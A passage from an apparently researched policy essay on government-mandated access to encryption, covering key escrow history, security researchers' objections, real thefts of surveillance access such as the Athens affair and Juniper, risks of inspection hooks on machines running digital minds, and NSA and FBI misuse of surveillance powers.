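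By 1996 the Clipper chip was defunct, but the government kept pursuing escrow through schemes it called "key recovery", again using export licences as the incentive. From January 1997 a company could export some products without escrow for two years if it submitted detailed plans to develop products with escrow. Few of these plans produced much, and by 2000 the government had relaxed the export rules enough for companies to sell ordinary products with strong encryption to most commercial customers abroad. Diffie and Landau observe that escrow faded away without being officially renounced. NIST did not withdraw the Clipper standard until 19 October 2015, according to NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, has since cited Clipper as a warning against building outside access into its own products.

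For some time, strong encryption did not make wiretaps useless, though the police had feared it would. Blaze cites official figures showing that investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010 and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy, or the key, on a computer. These figures cover only wiretaps and predate Apple and Google encrypting customers' phones so that the companies themselves could not unlock them, so they can't settle the later disputes. They do suggest that the government in the 1990s overestimated what it would lose by giving up Clipper.

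### The key database that nobody had much reason to rob

Security researchers later argued that any large store of keys endangers everyone whose keys are in it. Sessions had conceded part of this point in February 1993, when he told the National Security Council that a compromise of the key list "could allow unauthorized access" to encrypted calls. Losing the list would also have locked out the police. Blaze thought a growing database of keys would be a very attractive target.

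Clipper provides almost no evidence about how likely such a theft was. Denning and Smid described the safeguards at length but did not try to assess how well they would work, and when they wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released any operational half-keys. The database never covered millions of phones, and most of the phones it did cover belonged to the government and were still in their boxes, so a foreign spy who stole both sets of disks would have gained little, and a corrupt official would have found few private conversations to listen to.

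Even a perfect record in those years would have been weak evidence about the system the government meant to build. The early safeguards relied on safes, floppy disks and officers who travelled in pairs, which made it hard to steal keys in bulk but slowed each wiretap. In the final version, the escrow agents would have stored the half-keys on computers and sent them to the police electronically, with the aim of decrypting a suspect's calls within two hours of a valid request.

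## Why did security researchers argue that mandated access makes systems unsafe?

The American government's key recovery rules of the late 1990s kept the Clipper chip's response target, requiring key holders to answer police requests within two hours, day or night. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists including Blaze and Diffie, set out the technical risks and costs of meeting such demands. Blaze said that key recovery would be "extraordinarily hard" to design, build and operate safely, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997).

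All eleven returned to the subject in 2015 with four more colleagues, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages and phones. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argue that exceptional access would do more damage than it would have 20 years earlier, because society had come to depend far more on encryption. They object to what companies would have to build so that every lawful surveillance order succeeded, not to the orders themselves.

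### Keeping keys that apps would otherwise delete

Many messaging apps use a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards. This practice, called forward secrecy, prevents someone who breaks in later from reading earlier messages. Suppose a spy records an app's encrypted traffic for 1,000 days, then breaks into the company's network and stays for ten days before anyone notices. With forward secrecy, he can read at most the messages from those ten days.

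Escrow would expose far more. In the most commonly suggested design, the app encrypts each message key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent, and sends both copies with the message. The agent has a private key that unlocks all of its copies. A spy who steals that key can read all 1,000 days of messages, plus any sent before the agent changes the key. Abelson and colleagues write that every known method of third-party escrow is incompatible with forward secrecy.

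The further back the police want to look, the more messages a theft exposes. An agent could switch to a new key each month and destroy each one after a year, so a thief would get about a year of messages, which is much less than all of them but much more than ten days' worth.

Apps also use authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key is used both to hide a message and to verify who sent it and that nobody has changed it. Anyone else who gets the key can forge messages as well as read them. A detective with the key to a drug dealer's chat could send a customer a message that seemed to come from the dealer, and a defence lawyer could raise that possibility even if the detective was honest. Engineers could go back to separate keys for secrecy and authentication, as in the 1990s, but Abelson and colleagues say this would double the computing work and create new chances for mistakes.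 If an inspection hook revealed such a key, an inspector with permission only to read a digital mind's messages could also fake them.

### More parts and more mistakes

Encryption software is hard to get right even without an escrow agent. Programmers left one basic check out of OpenSSL, which about two-thirds of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The resulting flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft. Researchers took 17 years to find a flaw in a well-known protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) published in 1978.

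A new feature may interact badly with any of the existing ones, so the number of things to check grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. An access feature must also work with people and organisations outside the product. The second edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies that might request keys. For every request, the agent holding the keys would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the right key, send it securely and record what happened. An officer's electronic identification would also depend on a key, and anyone who stole that key could use it to request others.

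Users normally help find faults by noticing when something goes wrong, but an access feature has to work without the user noticing, which makes it harder to test. Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch it examined that had government-mandated wiretapping features. Their source is a private communication from a former NSA official to co-author Susan Landau, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were.

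A mandate can also leave flaws behind after a government drops it. The export rules of the 1990s led companies to build weak encryption into web software. Attackers could still exploit that encryption in 2015 because some website owners kept accepting it to avoid losing customers with old browsers.

### One theft instead of a million

A spy who wants to read a million people's messages must normally break into a million phones or find a flaw that they share. Suppose breaking into each phone costs $1,000, or $1 billion for all of them. If all the phones depend on one escrow key and the spy can steal it for $50 million, the cost falls to $50 a phone, which makes the key worth a far more elaborate attack than any single phone.

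Engineers usually protect such valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them between several holders. The Clipper escrow agents did both at first. Abelson and colleagues argue that these precautions would be impractical because police need access quickly. They point to the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which hurt many agencies at once because they all relied on one insecure office.

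### Which governments may ask?

Abelson and colleagues think jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. It is unclear whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China must give the Chinese police access. It is also unclear whether, when an American writes to someone in China, each government would hold a key or both would have to agree before either could read the message. Terrorism investigators are especially likely to want the phones of foreign visitors, which would have no American key. If American border guards loaded one, guards elsewhere could cite that precedent to put spyware on Americans' phones. Criminals could also get their software from a country that didn't cooperate.

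Sharing access also increases the risk of theft. Suppose each government with a key to all of an app's messages has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in any year. If 50 governments hold such keys and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one key is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Giving each government a key only to its own residents' messages would limit the damage from each theft, but someone would then have to determine where every user lived.

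*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson 2018), written by two officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, offers a partial answer. It proposes a minimum standard of privacy protection and oversight for any country that wants access. The governments with authority over the companies, rather than the companies themselves, would decide which countries met it. The paper suggests the American CLOUD Act, which lets allies make agreements to obtain data from American companies, as a possible model. In 2025, after the press reported Britain's secret order to Apple, a speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing accused Britain of exploiting that law to attack American data security. If Britain and the United States can disagree about such an arrangement, extending it to less friendly countries would be harder.

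### What a proposal would have to explain

Abelson and colleagues had no detailed government plan to examine. They end with questions that they want answered before anyone drafts a law:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which encrypted systems does the law cover, and does it include machines that communicate only with each other? Must companies supply readable text or just keys? May users add their own encryption? Who resolves conflicts between national rules? How does the design allow secret surveillance of a few suspects but prevent it for whole populations? Are there exceptions for research and teaching, or for companies that fear violating human rights? Does anonymous communication stay legal? |
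| Design | What are the expected costs and benefits? What security standards apply, who tests the prototypes and how long do companies have to comply? What happens to existing products that can't comply? Which governments and foreign companies take part in the design? Can outside experts review the technical details? |
| Operation | Who enforces the rules, and who sets and repairs the technical standards? Do governments supply the software? Must apps have a certificate before they go on sale? Who is liable if a fault exposes everyone's data or someone steals a master key? How many companies would leave the market? |
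| Review | Who monitors the benefits, costs and abuses? When does the law expire, and what would end it early? How can governments stop companies from responding by encrypting less? How much economic damage would be too much? |

### The case that evidence is "going dark"

"Going dark" is the FBI's term for losing evidence that it may legally collect but cannot read. Comey and Admiral Rogers both asked for a "front door", and Comey argued that companies would find it safer to design access in from the start than to improvise it later. Cameron argued that a country should not allow communications that the state cannot read even with a signed warrant.

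The case for mandated access has become stronger in some ways since phone makers turned encryption on by default, because criminals now benefit from encryption without having to know or care about it. More crimes also leave digital evidence, and officials say other sources of such evidence are often poor substitutes. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in 2024, the FBI's director told a hearing that the bureau had obtained some content from the attacker's devices but couldn't see everything, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI and privacy hawks clash over encryption after Trump assassination attempt*.

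Police still make this case. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) records their complaint about "warrant-proof encryption", and NTD's *FBI Issues Warning About Apple’s iPhone Encryption* (2025) quotes the FBI's website, where the bureau blames such encryption for "lawless digital spaces" in which people exploit children and sell drugs. Researchers still object, and by 1 December 2026, 594 scientists in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), a letter opposing indiscriminate scanning of messages in the European Union.

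Supporters of access can accept that it carries risk and still argue that it makes people safer. A child also loses security when their abuser goes free because the police can't open a phone. *Talking in the Dark* describes the recent dispute as a disagreement about which policy keeps people safer, whereas earlier writers saw a conflict between state security and individual privacy.

The FBI's forecasts have a poor record, however. In 1992 its telephone specialists warned that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. Abelson and colleagues reply that police surveillance became much more effective. That error doesn't settle the question about modern phones, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

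### GCHQ's principles and the extra participant

Levy and Robinson thought both sides had argued too much in the abstract. They proposed six principles, which can be put briefly as follows:

1. Governments should seek access only with legal authority, for a legitimate need and when no less intrusive method would do.
2. Investigators must adapt to new technology, and companies shouldn't knowingly remove useful access if their customers gain nothing from the change.
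3. Investigators can't expect to get everything every time, even when their need is legitimate.
4. Access must be targeted, and a person at the company must take part in every request.
5. Access shouldn't fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.
6. Governments must be open about how access works and how often they use it.

Chloe Squires, a director at the Home Office, testified that the British government was using these principles to frame its dealings with technology companies. Levy and Robinson concede a good deal to the critics. They call a global key under government control "catastrophically dumb", and they reject relying entirely on hacking suspects' devices, because governments would have to stockpile security flaws that they should be helping companies fix.

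They suggest that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a chat or call as another participant. The company usually controls the system that gives each phone the list of participants, so it could add an extra device and suppress the notification. The messages would still be encrypted end to end, with the police device as an additional endpoint. This largely avoids the problem with forward secrecy, because the police would receive only messages sent after they joined and the app could still delete old keys. It also needs no store of escrowed keys.

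*Ghosts in Your Machine* (Privacy International, 2019) reproduces a letter in which a coalition of organisations, companies and researchers replied that the plan was a serious threat to cybersecurity, privacy and free expression. The plan is hard to reconcile with the fifth principle, because users rely on an app to show them who is listening and the plan requires the app to mislead some of them. Once the software can hide a participant, an intruder or a dishonest employee who controls the company's identity system could hide one too. Levy and Robinson answer that a company can already harm its users' security if it chooses, and that the plan is no more intrusive than a traditional wiretap.

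### The National Academies' eight questions

In 2018 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government, tried to give both sides a common way to judge proposals. Its 14 members included Landau, an official from the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation and employees of Microsoft, Intel and Google. Its instructions ruled out deciding whether governments should require access. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) asks the following about any policy, including passing no law at all:

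1. Would it give investigators readable data on the scale, and with the speed and reliability, that they want?
2. How would it affect the security of that data or device, and cybersecurity in general?
3. How would it affect the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of suspects and everyone else?
4. What would it do to commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
5. How much would it cost, and who would pay?
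6. Is it consistent with existing law and other government priorities?
7. How would other countries affect the policy, and how would it affect them?
8. Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively over time?

The list includes questions for supporters of access as well as for designers. A proposal does badly on the first question, however secure it is, if most serious criminals would switch to an app that doesn't comply with the law. But the committee didn't weight the questions, so two people could agree on all eight answers and still disagree about the policy.

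### Impossible, or not yet shown to be safe?

Abelson and colleagues call the demands for access "unworkable in practice". Schneier, one of those colleagues, later wrote in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal* (2019) that "pretty much all technologists" in computer security and cryptography think eavesdropping features make systems fundamentally less secure. Levy and Robinson, both mathematicians, warn against claiming that the problem is either totally solved or totally insoluble.

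The researchers' argument shows that mandated access adds some risk, because it creates another route to the data that somebody unauthorised might find or steal. The National Academies committee agreed that this necessarily weakens security "to some degree". The size of the risk depends on the design.

In 1998 Abelson and colleagues wrote that small systems for recovering keys are not difficult to build, and many companies already keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops. They traced much of the danger to the government's demands that access be secret from the user, cover all encryption and work quickly. Part of the argument might not apply to a design that dropped one of these demands. For example, police who had to hold a suspect's phone and wait a week would find it much harder to search a million phones. Inspectors of computers that run digital minds might not need secrecy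 or speed, but they would still need to cover every machine capable of running one.

Technology companies also show that an organisation can guard an extremely valuable key, which weakens the claim that no such key could ever be safe. A phone maker, for example, signs software updates with a key that a thief might be able to use to send malicious software to many customers. But a company signs updates fairly rarely and with its own staff, whereas an access key would have to serve thousands of outside agencies. Abelson and colleagues point out that a recovery agent exposes its secret key to theft or misuse each time it uses the key.

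The argument therefore shows that nobody had demonstrated a safe design on the scale governments wanted, not that safe access is impossible. In 1998 the researchers knew of no proposal that had received the necessary analysis, and in 2015 they had no concrete proposal to analyse. The National Academies committee heard three proposals in 2018, but judging them was outside its task. Since a mistake could affect every user, it seems fair to expect the people who want access to provide evidence that it would be safe.

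### Stolen secrets and unsolved crimes

A rough calculation shows why the two harms are hard to compare. Suppose a law covers 100 million users, and a mass theft would cost them $100 each, or $10 billion in total. If the law raises the yearly chance of such a theft by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If access also solves 1,000 extra serious crimes a year, the benefit exceeds the loss when solving each crime is worth more than $100,000. That threshold falls to $10,000 if the added risk is 0.1 points, and rises to $1 million if it is 10 points. Nobody knows the risk accurately enough to choose between these figures, and money is a poor measure of the harm to an abused child or an exposed dissident.

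The number of extra crimes solved is just as uncertain. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data", as The Intercept (2015) reported. She also rejected the official wiretap counts, in which agents rarely encountered encryption. According to another article in The Intercept (2015), she told reporters that agents don't seek a wiretap at all when they expect a suspect to use an encrypted device. Her objection is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown.

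Court records have a similar gap, because a case that collapses for lack of readable messages may never reach court. In *Going dark?*, Hartel and van Wegberg (2021) used public Dutch judgments to compare offenders who relied on end-to-end encryption with those who did not. The courts appeared to be equally successful in convicting both groups, but Hartel and van Wegberg say their data cannot show how encryption affects investigations.

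The benefit of mandated access also depends on what the police can do without it. *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* (Schneier, 2026) describes how German customs investigators have read messages on both apps by linking their own computer to a suspect's account. They either get the suspect's phone or intercept a verification code, sometimes by tricking the suspect. Like Levy and Robinson's plan, this adds a device to the conversation, but the police do it to one suspect at a time and the company doesn't have to change everyone's app.

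## Has access built for governments been stolen?

Intruders have taken over access features, or broken into the systems around them, in at least four major cases since 2004. In Greece, they used idle wiretapping software in a telephone network. At Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, they replaced one number in a product that may already have contained an American backdoor. At Google, they reached records of whom the American government was watching, and in the Salt Typhoon campaign they broke into telephone companies. None of the four cases involved the theft of a master key from an escrow agent, which is what critics of escrow usually describe.

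### The Greek prime minister's phone

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company, used telephone exchanges made by Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that a wiretap on these exchanges normally involves two programs. One copies a suspect's calls to a police line. The other, an optional extra, lets the company's staff enter court orders and keeps a list of them. An auditor can compare that list with the wiretaps that are running, and a wiretap without an order is probably illegal.

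In early 2003, Vodafone received an upgrade that included the program for copying calls, but it had not bought the program that records wiretap orders. It therefore had the means to tap its customers' phones but no list of orders to check the taps against.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, somebody installed hidden software in three of the exchanges. The software used the copying program to send the calls of about 100 people to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

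The taps ran for about seven months and were discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the new version stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what seemed an ordinary fault, and on 4 March Ericsson reported the unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal four days later, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones.

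Vodafone also lost much of the evidence. It kept the exchanges' activity logs for only five days, wiped other access records during an upgrade that July, and later destroyed the visitors' books on schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible, whether they had help from inside the company, or how many calls they had recorded.

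### One changed number at Juniper

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, to its NetScreen firewalls. These devices guard an organisation's network and encrypt traffic between its sites.

The random number generator Dual EC relies on a public constant called Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain that whoever chooses Q can, but need not, arrange to hold a matching secret number. With that secret and a short sample of the generator's output, they can predict its later output. As far as published research shows, the generator is secure against people who lack the secret.

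Juniper chose its own Q and has never explained how, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew its secret. In 2012 intruders got into the company's source code and replaced its Q with another, presumably one whose secret they knew. For more than three years, Juniper's official updates delivered the intruders' Q to its customers. Checkoway and colleagues compare this to swapping the key of an escrow system. They add that creating such access in a product that didn't already have it would generally require far more extensive changes, which would be more likely to be noticed.

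Juniper announced in December 2015 that a review of its code had uncovered the change. Customers could not have found it by testing their firewalls, because the output looked as random as before. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the company had noticed a break-in in 2012 but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. Bloomberg's sources blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes all cyberattacks. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, Juniper blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit".

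Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders decrypted any customer's traffic, and Juniper warned its customers that they had no way to tell if theirs had been. Nobody has proven that the NSA meant Dual EC to be a backdoor, either. Documents leaked by Snowden suggest that it did, but the NSA declined to discuss the allegation with Bloomberg. In 2018 NSA officials told the staff of Ron Wyden, an American senator, about a "lessons learned" report on the algorithm. The agency has since said it can't find the report.

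### Google's record of surveillance targets

A company that receives surveillance orders has to keep track of them, and its records show whom the government suspects. In 2010, Google disclosed that hackers had stolen intellectual property and partly compromised some human rights activists' email accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese hackers who breached Google in 2010 gained access to thousands of surveillance orders* (2013). In 2013, current and former officials told reporters that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about targets of American surveillance, according to The Japan Times. iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* reports that some of the court orders in the database concerned foreign intelligence.

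*Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) dates the attack to late 2009 and cites former officials who thought China was looking for its own agents among the accounts under surveillance. If China learned that investigators were watching an agent's Gmail account, it could withdraw the agent or use the account to mislead them. It did not need to read anyone's email to do either. The officials did not know how much the intruders had learned, and the public accounts do not establish how long the intruders could see the database.

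### Salt Typhoon

Security researchers use the name Salt Typhoon for a hacking group that Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links to China's Ministry of State Security. Its intrusions into American telephone companies became public in 2024. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group broke into at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of companies in the hundreds.

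CPO Magazine describes the campaign as an attempt to reach police wiretap systems. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the intruders had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The intruders therefore reached material connected with surveillance, but this doesn't establish that they got in through the wiretap equipment or used it to listen to calls. They also took phone records, which companies keep for billing and would have even without a wiretap law.

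T-Mobile largely escaped because its staff spent months searching for suspicious activity. Its security chief and three colleagues eventually found a compromised machine in a data centre in Washington state and cut its cable.

Official findings were still emerging in August 2026, when a bipartisan report from the House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). One of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This alone does not prove that the carrier took part, because traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

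In November Gallagher revealed that CISA had received a report in June 2022 describing "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, and had withheld it from the public for four years. Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks, but that is uncertain. One weakness in the report was an old system that telephone networks use to exchange instructions. A former official told Gallagher that the intruders used this system for early reconnaissance but not to get in.

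### Which features did the law require?

| Case | Why the feature or record existed | Was there a legal mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Ericsson included the copying program in a software upgrade | Not clearly. The Greek decree on interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, after the taps had stopped |
| Juniper | The Pentagon tied some future contracts to Dual EC, according to Bloomberg | No |
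| Google | Google had to keep track of the orders it received | Indirectly. Google had to obey court orders, but that is different from a duty to build access in advance |
| Salt Typhoon | American telephone companies must be able to tap a suspect's calls | Yes, under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 |

SecurityWeek reports that Juniper said it included Dual EC because an unnamed customer asked for it. Evidently, a large customer can get a questionable feature into a product without a law requiring it.

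Only the American telephone companies were clearly under a mandate, and in their case it is hardest to judge how much the access feature contributed. In Greece and at Juniper, the feature plainly made the intruders' work easier. These cases are good evidence that intruders will exploit an access feature once it exists, but weaker evidence about what happens when a law requires one. A proper law might have helped in Greece by making Vodafone install the software that lists court orders. However, the Greek intruders also hid their taps from the exchange's own records, and Salt Typhoon got into the American companies even though they were under a law.

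### How many systems have never been robbed?

A failure rate can't be calculated from four cases without knowing how many systems could have failed. Telephone companies in many countries have run lawful intercept equipment for decades, and for most of them no theft has become public. That could mean thefts are rare, or that few are discovered or disclosed.

If 1,000 companies had each run such equipment for 20 years, and ten had had a theft that became public, the visible rate would be ten thefts in 20,000 company-years, or one in 2,000 a year. At that rate, a company would have about a 1 per cent chance of a theft over 20 years. If only one theft in 20 became public, the true rate would be one in 100 a year, and the chance over 20 years would be about 18 per cent. A government might accept the first risk and reject the second, but the public record would be the same in both cases.

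Some victims never notice the theft. Vodafone might have taken much longer to find the Greek taps if the intruders had tested their update better. After somebody published a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, the agency admitted in an internal 2017 report that if a hostile state had taken them and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report on Stolen Hacking Tools*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes the passage and adds that the same was true of most data on the agency's mission systems.

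Other victims notice a breach but keep quiet about it. Wyden (2025) complained to the Supreme Court that the federal courts had still not explained a 2020 hack of their filing system. When a breach involves surveillance, the victim also has a defensible reason to keep quiet, because a full account of the theft could warn suspects. CPO Magazine notes that the FBI does not usually disclose breaches of its own systems.

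A breach that the FBI disclosed in 2026 might count as a fifth case. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026) reports that in February, FBI analysts noticed abnormal log activity on a network that held call metadata, surveillance results and personal details of people under investigation. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the bureau uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps and classed the breach as a "major incident". TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* (2026) links the hackers to China. Perfect security at the telephone companies would not have protected this information, because the FBI already had it.

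### Attackers with AI agents

All four of the main cases began before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

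The British centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. Cheaper attacks still matter for access features, because few people used to have the skills to exploit them. The Greek intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for a type of exchange that few programmers understood. That shortage of expertise protected other telephone companies, and AI may be reducing it. Defenders can also use AI to review code, which might have exposed the change at Juniper sooner. The net effect is hard to predict, but a government that relied on the record up to 2025 could easily underestimate the risk, especially for companies that are slow to fix known faults.

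### What a thief could do with an inspection hook

Someone who stole the access built for inspecting a computer that runs digital minds could read, copy or alter those minds, depending on what the access was designed to allow.

Someone who stole read-only inspection access might start by finding out whom the authorities were watching, as the intruders at Google did. If inspectors were closing in on a kidnapped mind, the kidnapper would know when to move it. Deeper access would expose memories and private thoughts, which a thief could use for blackmail. A digital mind couldn't protect itself the way people who suspect a wiretap can, by keeping certain subjects off the phone, because all its thinking happens on the machine that runs it.

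Someone able to copy a mind could kidnap it in the way Bostrom and Shulman describe, and they point out that exact copies are also useful for experiments. An attacker could search a stolen copy for psychological weaknesses, learn how to exploit them, and then do the same to every mind copied from the same original. Suppose one lie in 10,000 would persuade a particular mind to reveal its employer's passwords. An attacker who tried the lies on the real mind would arouse suspicion long before finding the right one. With a stolen copy, he could try all 10,000, restoring the copy to its earlier state after each failure. If 50,000 other minds had been copied from the same original, the lie that worked would probably work on most of them, at least until their experiences had made them different people.

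The power to alter digital minds is the most dangerous kind of access to have stolen, because the thief could kill the minds or change what they want. An army that massacres a human population also destroys the economy it might have captured, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone who replaced a population of digital minds would keep its output. A conqueror would have more to gain from doing this than from massacring humans, and if it was unclear who was responsible, as in Greece, it would be harder to threaten retaliation.

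Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that a large part of the expected damage from cyberattacks may come from rare, very destructive attacks on a weakness many systems share. An inspection hook required on every mind host could be such a weakness. If 99 thefts harmed one mind each and the hundredth replaced a million minds, the average would be about 10,000 victims per theft, so years of minor incidents would be a poor guide to the danger.

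Digital minds might not report an intrusion. Vodafone learned of its intruders because text messages failed to arrive, but a thief able to alter the minds could make them forget the intrusion or feel content with it.

### Why changing the password would repair less

After a theft, a company normally changes its passwords or keys and repairs the fault. That can keep the thief out, but it doesn't recover what was stolen. Juniper's repairs in 2015 could not protect traffic that the intruders had already recorded. Its first repair merely restored the original Q, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered research by Checkoway and colleagues. Still, much stolen information loses its value. A stolen card number is useless once the bank replaces the card, and a recording of a minister's call about next week's negotiations is worth little a year later.

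A stolen digital mind would remain a victim for as long as the thief kept it running, even if the hook were removed. If the police seized his computer, they could rescue the instances on it, but they might never know whether he had made others. Nobody could reissue the mind the way a bank reissues a stolen card, because the weaknesses the thief had discovered would be part of its character, and removing them would alter the victim.

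If a thief used stolen access to murder a digital mind, restoring a recent backup might undo the harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as a brain emulation, much as a patient survives a coma. On that view, the backup could save the murdered mind, and digital minds would be safer than humans in this respect. They also propose that earlier saved states of a mind could review later changes to it and veto the bad ones. Both remedies need backups that the thief could not reach, and each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

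The rescuers would also have to know when the tampering began. Juniper's altered software was in circulation for more than three years before the company told its customers. If a similar intrusion changed a digital mind, a backup from before the attack could lack more than three years of its life, or more than 30 if the mind ran at ten times normal speed. The altered version would presumably also be a mind, with its own memories and perhaps a wish to go on living, so deleting it to make room for the original could be a killing.

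## Have officials abused their access or widened its purposes?

Access can do harm even if nobody steals it. An official who is allowed to use it may break the rules, for instance by listening to a girlfriend's phone calls. The rules may also be, or become, so loose that officials can use a power meant for investigating terrorists against people who drop litter. This second problem, mission creep, needs a different remedy, because an auditor who checks only whether staff obey the rules won't catch rules that allow too much.

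### Twelve cases at the NSA

In August 2013, after Snowden's leaks, the press reported that the NSA's inspector general had documented cases of staff deliberately misusing its surveillance systems. Senator Charles Grassley asked for details in a letter reprinted by River Cities' Reader (2013). The NSA (2013) replied that it had confirmed 12 cases since the start of 2003.

Eight of the cases involved a spouse or a current or former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and had the agency collect the calls, which included her husband's voice. Another targeted the phones of nine foreign women over about five years and listened to their conversations. On his first day with access, a member of the armed forces looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. He said he had wanted to practise. In another case, a man used his access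 only to try to learn a language.

| How the case came to light | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| An audit of searches | 4 |
| The agency's compliance office | 1 |
| The employee's own admission, or a lie detector test | 5 |
| A target's suspicion | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

An audit caught the searches for the former girlfriend's emails within four days, but misuse that audits missed could stay hidden for years. One man looked at his girlfriend's phone records in 2004 and admitted it in 2011, shortly before a lie detector test. The man who listened to the nine women came under investigation only because a woman he was sleeping with suspected him and told another government employee.

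Audits and compliance checks therefore found five of the 12 known cases, or six if they also found the unexplained one, and they missed any cases that remain unknown. This count is slightly unfair to the auditors, since some employees may have confessed before an audit could catch them. Auditing may also have improved, because the five cases it clearly found all date from 2005 or later, and most of the misuse it missed was earlier.

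Punishment was light. Seven of the 12 retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, found no sign of criminal penalties. It thought the low total could mean either that staff were very well behaved or that the audits were poor.

CBS News reported that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told senators there had been only 12 wilful violations in ten years. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that he worried more about what the law allowed than about violations of it. Alexander's figure left out mistakes and carelessness, which were far more common at the FBI.

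### Nearly 300,000 improper searches at the FBI

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. The government told McDaniel that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

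The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search it for an American's name, but only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Staff often ignored that condition. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme largely in secret, detailed nearly 300,000 abuses logged between 2020 and early 2021, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). Judge Rudolph Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that the court might have to limit the FBI's access.

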